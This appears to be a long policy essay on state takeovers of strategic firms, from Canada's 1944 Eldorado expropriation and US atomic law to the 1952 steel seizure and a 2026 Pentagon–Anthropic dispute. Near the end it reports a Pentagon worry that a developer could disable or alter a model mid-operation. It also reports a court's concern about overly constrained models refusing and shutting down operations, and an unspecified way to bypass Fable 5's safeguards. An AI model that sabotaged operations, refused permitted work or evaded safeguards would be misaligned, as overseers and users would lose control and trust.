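The government took all of Eldorado's shares under an order dated January 27, 1944, and announced the takeover in Parliament the next day. It paid $1.35 a share, or more than $5 million in total. The directors agreed that the price was fair, according to *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962). When shareholders complained of high-handed treatment, officials told them bluntly not to ask questions. The shareholders got no explanation until August 1945.

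Outsiders could not judge the price, because Eldorado's value depended on orders that the government was keeping secret. The price was about eighteen times the company's 1942 profit, which looks generous given that Eldorado had recently closed its only mine. But by the start of 1947 the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, had contracted to pay Eldorado about $5.1 million for uranium oxide and another $2.8 million for refining African ore. These sums do not prove that the shareholders lost out, because they were revenue rather than profit and some of the contracts came after the expropriation.

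The government expropriated the company mainly to secure the supply of uranium, but Time's *Suspicions* reports that officials had also noticed irregular sales and a possible attempt to form a cartel with Belgian uranium interests. The Walrus, drawing on government archives, reports that Carl French, a director, Marcel Pochon, who ran the refinery, and Boris Pregel, the company's sales agent in New York, diverted business to companies they secretly owned. Pregel sent invoices in the names of his own firms, and audits found uranium missing.

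All three men kept working for Eldorado after the government took the shares, until at least April 1945, when police seized their papers. The government had French and Pochon arrested that December but then abandoned the criminal case, arguing that a trial would reveal military secrets. Instead, it sued French and Pregel for about $2.7 million and settled on terms it did not publish. The Walrus concludes that officials were also hiding embarrassing deals, including government-approved sales of uranium to the Soviet Union in 1943. LaBine stayed until 1947, when Howe replaced him.

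The Allies knew of only two rich sources of uranium, Great Bear Lake and the Congo, and only Port Hope could quickly refine ore from either. An ordinary supply contract would not have solved Canada's problem, because Canada would have had to wait behind the US Army. The Port Hope refinery proved more important than the Great Bear Lake mine. By 1947 the Congo had supplied 72 percent of the Manhattan Project's uranium and Canada only 9 percent, but much of the Congolese ore had passed through Port Hope.

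Eldorado is a clear case of the strategic-asset route. The company had been close to bankruptcy before demand for uranium rose, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited*, but American orders had already rescued it when the government took it over. The government kept it for more than four decades, began privatizing it in 1988, and had sold its last interest in the successor company, Cameco, by February 1995.

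Private firms returned to uranium mining much sooner, after Canada lifted its wartime restrictions at the end of 1947. They owned their mines but still had to sell through Eldorado, which supplied the American government, so they depended on American purchases to stay open. In November 1959 the United States announced that it would not take up its options to buy more Canadian uranium. The number of people working in the mines fell from 13,626 in August 1959 to about 6,000 by the end of 1960.

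### The American monopoly

Almost nobody had made fissionable material before the Manhattan Project, so the government had no comparable American company to seize. It paid for new plants and hired private contractors to run them, as it had in aluminum. The engineering firm Stone & Webster bought uranium for the army. Mallinckrodt, a chemical company in St. Louis, purified it. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. By the end of 1946 the project had spent nearly $2 billion.

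After the war Congress had to decide who would control the atomic program. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against an early proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which provided for military oversight. Congress eventually passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. If a committee of military officers objected to a commission decision and the secretary of war or of the navy agreed, the president would settle the matter.

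The act gave the commission title to all fissionable material in the country and required just compensation for private owners. It also banned private ownership of the plants that made the material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission could lend small amounts of the material to researchers, but had to take it back from anyone who ignored its safety standards.

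Ore remained private property. A mine owner needed a license to transfer uranium after digging it up, and the commission could requisition supplies or guarantee a price for them. Congress therefore nationalized only the steps between ore and bomb, and regulated or bought the rest.

The act also banned patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for compensation, according to the text in the National Security Agency's *New Laws*.

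The 1946 act's secrecy rule was more unusual. Information is normally public until an official classifies it, but the act made a whole category, called "restricted data", secret until the commission decided to release it. The category covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person has never worked for the government.

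The government used this rule in 1979 to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with freedom of the press.

Secrecy had mixed results as a security measure. The act cut off most cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner, which then built its own bomb. It also came after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had passed secrets from the project to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

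### Private reactors and private fuel

By the early 1950s American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and officials worried that other countries would do so first. Congress changed the law in two steps:

| | 1946 act | 1954 act | 1964 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Government only | Private firms, under license | No change |
| Fissionable material | Government only | Government owned it; licensed firms could use it | Private firms could own it, under license |
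| Patents | None for weapons or for making fissionable material | None for weapons | No change |
| Information | Secret until released | Still secret until released, but companies could apply for access | No change |

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress justified regulation partly by saying that reactor companies would be using "the property of the United States". Ten years later it removed that finding and another that called government ownership of the material essential for defense, according to statutory notes republished on CustomsMobile. The government went on enriching uranium for power stations until it sold that business to investors in 1998. It has kept both its monopoly on nuclear weapons and the secrecy rule.

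Private companies therefore got access to the technology without the freedom that most industries have. They also asked the state to share their risk. In 1957 Congress limited what a reactor owner would have to pay after an accident and promised public money to cover part of the damage.

### One agency as promoter and regulator

The 1954 act required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage companies to build reactors and to decide whether those reactors were safe. The commission also ran the weapons program. Critics argued that an agency with a stake in the industry's success would be reluctant to delay it.

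The two duties came into conflict in 1956. A group led by the utility Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to say the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. The commission did not at first publish their report. That August it approved construction on the condition that the group resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor.

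Labor unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit 7 to 2, ruling that the commission could postpone its final safety finding until it issued an operating license. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that officials would find it hard to refuse a license once a company had spent its money. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor's fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident supports the advisers' doubts about the design, but the plant's other safeguards worked.

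Uranium miners fared worse. The 1946 act required licenses for ore only after it was removed from the ground, and the commission took this to mean it had no authority over the air in private mines. The commission was also the main buyer of the ore, so better ventilation would have raised its costs. Many miners who breathed radioactive radon gas later died of lung cancer. The federal government did not set an enforceable limit on their exposure until 1967. Congress apologized and offered compensation in 1990.

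Canada's record suggests that public ownership would not have protected them. Wagner writes that Indigenous Dene workers carried sacks of Eldorado's uranium concentrate on their backs and that nobody told them about the danger of radiation. Many later died of cancer, though it is hard to establish how many of those deaths the ore caused. By 2022 the Canadian government had committed $2.6 billion to cleaning up the radioactive waste that Eldorado left around Port Hope, both as a private company and as a state one.

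Defenders of the Atomic Energy Commission had a reasonable case against a separate regulator. In 1954 nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the commission or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have had to rely on them. People who built reactors also knew what could go wrong with them. The commission put its licensing staff under a separate director in 1961. No accident at a commercial power station it licensed is known to have killed a member of the public. The deadliest American reactor accident of the period killed three operators in January 1961, at an experimental army reactor in Idaho that the commission owned and did not have to license.

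That argument weakened as the industry grew and outside experts became available. In the early 1970s, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work in ordinary power reactors. Scientists from the commission's own laboratories voiced similar doubts at public hearings that began in 1972. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and split its work between regulatory and research bodies, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* notes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. The research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, kept the weapons plants and largely supervised their safety itself.

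The split did not fix safety regulation, even for power stations. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the new regulator's organization, staff and attitudes left it unable to ensure acceptable safety. Many of its officials had come from the old agency and kept their old habits.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that AI is heading toward government control of its strategic uses, as happened with nuclear technology. Grogan acknowledges that nuclear technology was under government control from the beginning and that model weights can spread around the world within hours, which are large exceptions to the comparison. Grogan also cites encryption, which companies developed and which spread beyond regulators' reach despite official attempts to restrict it. Model weights are information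 too, so in this respect they resemble encryption more than uranium.

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and an owner who hands it over no longer has it. A government that seizes model weights, however, cannot be sure that it has the only copy. Advanced AI chips are more like uranium because they are physical and expensive, and few companies can make them. The importance of the Port Hope refinery suggests that a state wanting control of AI would look for the bottleneck in the supply chain, which might not be the AI developer.

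Even chips would be harder to regulate than fissionable material. Congress could exempt small nuclear facilities in 1946 because the amount of material needed for a bomb changes slowly. An AI law could similarly exempt small computing clusters, but officials would have to revise the threshold repeatedly because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability.

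The 1946 act was also cheap, because it outlawed a private business that hardly existed. Even taking over Eldorado, an existing company, cost only about $5 million. By contrast, Anthropic hoped to list at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a ban on private AI models would also hurt the businesses that rely on them. Proposals for a central state AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project need to account for owners and customers that General Leslie Groves, who directed the original, never had to consider.

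The gradual way Canada took over Eldorado depended much less on the nature of uranium. Officials first bought shares. Howe then told Eldorado's owners where to send their uranium while they were still running a nominally private company, and the government took the whole company only when these steps had proved inadequate. The US government could not easily buy shares in a large AI developer in secret, since investors normally have to disclose a stake of more than 5 percent in a listed company. But it could claim priority over a developer's output, or restrict who else may buy that output, long before it owned any of the developer.

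Congress could also copy the secrecy rule without nationalizing any AI company, by making certain training methods secret by default, wherever someone discovered them. The rule would work less well than it did in 1946, when most of the relevant knowledge was already inside a secret government program. AI researchers have published much of what they know, and they often move between companies and countries. The law would also stop outside researchers from checking developers' safety claims, and the agency enforcing it might want the technology to advance quickly.

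## The 1952 steel seizure and the legal limits on a takeover

During the Second World War, the US government took over dozens of working companies, some for only a few weeks. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court made him give them back. Congress had authorized most of the wartime seizures but not this one, and the need for congressional authorization is still the main legal limit on a forced takeover in the United States.

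### Plant seizures, 1941–1945

Hanna's list of the wartime seizures, which draws on the army study *Industrialists in olive drab* (Ohly, 1999), has 64 entries. Some entries cover a single factory, but one covers 3,300 coal mines and another 565 railroads. Seizures became more frequent as the war went on, and 45 of the entries date from 1944 or 1945. In the three months before Japan surrendered, the government was taking over about one plant a week.

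Most of the seizures began with a labor dispute. In June 1941, six months before the country entered the war, a strike stopped work at North American Aviation, a military aircraft maker in California, and President Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take over the plant. Employers could provoke a seizure too. S. A. Woods, a Massachusetts arms manufacturer, lost control of its factory in 1942 after rejecting an arbitration result that the National War Labor Board had approved. Sewell Avery, chairman of Montgomery Ward, refused to honor union contracts or obey the board, and in April 1944 soldiers removed him from his Chicago office by force. Montgomery Ward was mainly a department store chain, so the government was probably defending the board's authority more than protecting military supplies.

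White transit workers in Philadelphia went on strike in August 1944 to stop black colleagues from becoming operators, and war production in the city halted. The army ran the system for two weeks. It ended the strike with troops, arrests and the threat of dismissal, and black operators began their training.

The government held the railroads for 19 days in the winter of 1943–44. It made railroad presidents colonels and put them in charge of seven regions, so largely the same people ran the trains. It wanted uninterrupted production and had little reason to stay once everyone was back at work. The government kept companies much longer when it objected to their owners. It took control of 17 American subsidiaries of German and Japanese firms and owned them for a median of seven years.

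At first, officials were unsure which law allowed the seizures. They relied on the president's wartime powers under the Constitution and on two older statutes about military orders. In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto, and it let him take over any facility that could serve war production. Ohly thought the act, which expired after the war, put the seizures "beyond the probability of successful legal attack".

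### Truman takes the steel mills

By the end of 1951 the United States was fighting in Korea without a declaration of war. The steel companies were making record profits, and their contracts with the United Steelworkers were about to run out. The companies refused to raise wages unless the government, which controlled prices, let them charge more for steel. The government would not discuss prices until the companies and the union had agreed on wages.

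The union postponed its strike at Truman's request while a federal wage board studied the dispute. In March 1952 the board recommended terms that mostly favored the workers. The companies demanded a large price increase in return, the talks collapsed, and the union announced that it would strike. On April 8 Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take over the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

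Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action. Much of the press opposed the seizure, although it had not opposed the takeovers during the two world wars. The companies sued immediately and won in the district court, but an appeals court suspended that ruling, so the government kept the mills while the case went to the Supreme Court.

In *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2, 1952, by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to settle labor disputes. The Defense Production Act did let the president requisition property, but government lawyers had called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming"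 for the crisis.

Hanna reports that only two of the six justices in the majority, Black and William Douglas, thought a seizure always needed authorization from Congress. The other four left room for a president to act alone in some circumstances but, unlike the three dissenters, did not think the Korean emergency was serious enough.

Truman returned the mills, and 600,000 steelworkers went on strike for seven weeks. They won roughly the pay the board had recommended, and the companies got a large price increase. During the strike, Truman considered a second seizure under section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which lets the president take over a plant that fails to fill a military order. Hanna thinks this would probably have been legal.

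### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Robert Jackson's separate one. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has said about the matter, and he described three situations.

A president has the most power when acting with authorization from Congress. In August 1950 Truman seized 195 railroads to prevent a strike, under the same 1916 law that Wilson used in 1917. The government held them until 1952 without a court defeat like the one over steel.

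When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain. His example was Abraham Lincoln's Civil War suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. The Constitution does not specify who may suspend this right, and Congress later approved Lincoln's action.

A president has the least power when acting against the will of Congress. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this category because Congress had passed several laws on when the government could take private property and Truman had followed none of them.

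Truman's lawyers pointed out that Jackson, as attorney general in 1941, had defended the seizure of North American Aviation. Jackson replied that the company had contracts to supply the government, that Congress had authorized the seizure of plants that refused government orders, and that the company's managers had practically agreed to the seizure. He added that he did not feel bound as a judge by what he had argued as the government's advocate.

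Section 18 is still law, and so is a successor to one of the older statutes that Roosevelt's officials relied on. That successor applies in wartime or when war is imminent. A president who wanted to seize an AI developer would probably cite one of the two laws to show that Congress had agreed. But section 18 applies to articles and materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy for military use, and only after a company has failed to fill an order for them. The developer could argue that section 18 doesn't cover access to an AI model because that access is a service.

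### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act does not contain a general power of seizure. Congress passed the act in 1950 with seven sets of powers and let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The power to requisition property was among the four.

| Part of the act | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
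| Title I | Put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept such orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities | In force until December 11 |
| Title II | Requisition property | Expired in 1953 |
| Title III | Pay for more production through loans, loan guarantees and purchases | In force until December 11 |
| Titles IV–VI | Control prices, wages and credit, and settle labor disputes | Expired in 1953 |
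| Title VII | Collect information from companies and review foreign investments | Information power in force until December 11; investment review permanent |

A stopgap budget law moved the act's expiry from September 30 to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the budget became law on September 2. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the act for five years and amend it.

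Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than fifty times, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. During a lapse, federal agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings, though existing ones continue, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Frequent renewals also give Congress a chance to object to how a president uses the act. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act to punish American companies would destroy its bipartisan support.

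### Could the act reach an AI model?

In 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering power to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. His successor revoked the order. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to go further and use Title I against Anthropic, but it soon dropped the idea. No court has ruled on whether it could have done so.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that what the law allows depends on what the government demands. The safest demand would be for priority delivery of a product the company already sells. Agencies regularly place such orders, including for software. The government still pays for the product, and the company keeps its property.

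It is less clear whether the government could demand the same model without the developer's contractual limits on its use, such as a ban on mass surveillance. The government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, not the model. Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The developer could answer that the limits are part of its service and that it does not sell a model without them. By default, federal regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government, but presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War.

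Even if the government won this argument, it might not get what it wanted. jhallard imagines a military user who gets a model free of contractual limits, but the model still refuses certain requests because of how the developer trained it. The government would then have to demand retraining.

Retraining would be much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the country's highest military appeals court, who says that if Congress had meant to force companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical of officials who claim vast powers from vague laws. The government's best reply is that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

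Rozenshtein compares such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which explicitly lets the president compel companies, than the FBI had under a general law about court orders. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, but courts have not settled whether a developer's choices about its model's output are a form of expression.

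A demand for a copy of the model weights would raise a similar problem. Developers such as Anthropic sell access to their best models but keep the weights secret, so they could argue that they do not supply the weights. Congress also once included a power to requisition property in this act and let that power expire. Developers could cite this to help argue, in Jackson's terms, that the president was acting against the will of Congress.

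A company that ignores an order under the act risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. But the government may not need to use the act, because the threat of a long and uncertain legal fight can be enough to make a company give in.

### Paying for a takeover

Even when the government has the legal power to seize a business, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, including when the seizure is temporary.

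The leading case on temporary control, *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), concerned one of the coal mines that Roosevelt seized in May 1943. The mine lost money during the about five and a half months that the government held it. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that it had not really taken the mine and, by five votes to four, upheld an award of $2,241.26, the part of the loss that came from wage increases the government had required.

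Four of the five justices in the majority said that a government that takes over a business must bear the losses, just as it would expect to keep the profits. The fifth, Stanley Reed, would have made the government pay only for losses caused by its own decisions, so the broader rule never had a majority. If the government took control of an AI developer that was already losing money, the owners would want it to cover all the losses, including payments for computing power, while the government would argue for Reed's rule.

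The owners might also claim compensation for lost customers. During the war the army used an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the laundry's customers had to go elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner was owed compensation for that loss as well as rent for the building.

If the government copied a developer's model weights, the developer would have good grounds to demand payment even though it would still have the original, because the Supreme Court has recognized since 1984 that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. A court would find it hard to set the amount, because the developer might lose little if the copy stayed inside a secure military facility but a great deal if it leaked to competitors.

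In the steel case, Justice Douglas concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure or approve it afterwards, because only Congress can provide the money to compensate the owners.

### Seizure and rescue in law

To seize a company, a president needs a statute that covers it and money to compensate its owners, who can challenge the seizure and the price. Congress could remove most doubts about the president's authority by passing a new law, as it did in 1943, but the government would still have to pay the owners.

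A president could also act first and let the company sue. Truman held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him, and the companies then got their mills back intact. Eight weeks would be more than enough to copy an AI developer's weights, and a later ruling for the company might not undo the copying.

In a rescue, the company consents, so the government can obtain shares, board seats or a veto by contract and needs no power to seize them. The main legal question is where the money comes from. Congress had to pass new laws for the Conrail, Lockheed and first Chrysler rescues.

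An existing fund lets officials act without a new vote in Congress. When the bank Continental Illinois was failing in 1984, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, took over billions of dollars of its bad loans in return for 80 percent of the company. It also replaced the top managers and the board. Hanna reports that the agency had sold its stake by 1991, at a loss of $1.8 billion. AI developers have no comparable insurance fund.

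Consent also makes a lawsuit less likely, even when the government's authority is doubtful. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the failing insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government received almost 80 percent of the company. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no right to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the ruling against the Federal Reserve, saying that only AIG could bring the claim. After the rescue, Congress barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency powers to save a single company.

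The Pentagon's recent investments raise the same kind of doubt. It has never stated its legal basis for buying stakes in important suppliers, and *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) finds its likely justifications unconvincing. A company that wanted the money has little reason to sue, so Congress is more likely than the courts to impose limits. In June, a Senate defense panel proposed restrictions on such stakes and a board to oversee them, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

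The Defense Production Act is one existing source of money for a bailout. In 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the act, available until September 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that lawmakers wrote no further instructions into the law. The Trump administration has since committed money to coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline after the president declared such projects essential to national defense. A president could make a similar declaration about AI data centers. But $1 billion would cover little of the cost of rescuing a frontier AI developer, so a large bailout would almost certainly need a new vote in Congress.

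## Anthropic and the US government in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. In June the government went further and took temporary control over who could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. This is the closest the United States has come to taking over an AI developer by the strategic-asset route, though the government never tried to buy or seize the company.

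### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. Anthropic let the military use it to analyze foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

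These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to that policy.

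Anthropic's chief executive defended the two limits on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, although weapons that do so might one day be critical to national defense. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because, he argued, the law has not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

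Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both men meant what they said, they disagreed about little in practice beyond surveillance that the law still allows. The larger dispute was whether a supplier could set any limit that the law did not.

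### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never claim a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, though whether the act allows this is doubtful.

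Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one rested on Anthropic being a danger to national security and the other on Claude being essential to it. The threats were consistent as bargaining tactics, because each would have penalized Anthropic for refusing.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not cooperate during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon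 for up to six months.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation forbids

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them. Section 4713, from a 2018 act, can apply to all federal procurement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The government had never before applied the label to an American company.

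The label stops defense contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts, as the trade publication MeriTalk explains, but they can still use Claude in the rest of their business. Hegseth's post had gone much further. Under it, a company that used Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could not have worked for the military at all, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in an earlier ruling.

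Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. Anthropic made its forecasts while seeking protection from the court, and nobody can check them against what happened because Lin blocked many of the measures within a month. Government lawyers noted that Anthropic's valuation had since risen.

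### The arguments on each side

Michael, who had led the negotiations for the Pentagon, gave its reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

Michael later explained the "approval role" in a declaration to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

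Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. An upgrade means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before anyone uses it. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military could not check them as it checks hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

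Opacity is a problem with every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic. Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations.

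This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei had already offered to make the switch easier. But it is a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur, especially as the Pentagon was still trying to sign a contract with the company.

### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider bans before Lin in San Francisco, and the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington.

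Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252, which Congress wrote to deal with sabotage. She said the Pentagon could still choose another AI vendor.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic had relied on the 1952 steel ruling, but Lin was not persuaded that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The ruling helps Anthropic less than it helped the steel companies, because Truman had taken their mills, whereas Trump had told agencies to stop using a product.

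The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

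On September 25 the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, said it was reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses. He described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

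The two rulings can coexist because they concern different designations. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that the Pentagon had argued to the appeals court on September 3 that the designations rested on different laws and had different scopes and procedures. But that doesn't explain why Lin found retaliation and the majority did not in the same dispute. Anthropic cited the conflict on October 13 when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It also argued that the majority's ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

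### Mythos and the intelligence agencies

During the litigation, Anthropic released a model that parts of the government badly wanted. On April 7, it announced a program to use the new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which can help defenders repair their systems but can also help attackers break into them. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos from the public and offered it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software.

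Anthropic briefed several government agencies before making Mythos available outside the company, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on April 17. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, began using Mythos at about the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) gives the fullest account of that work. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Current and former officials described tests of whether Mythos could help break into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that ending its use would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA was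 using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an agency under Hegseth was relying on a company he had declared a security risk. Lin asked why the government would want to work with a company it considered an intolerable danger, and found that the government's lawyers had offered no evidence to explain this.

### The June export-control order

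At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

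Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had alerted officials.

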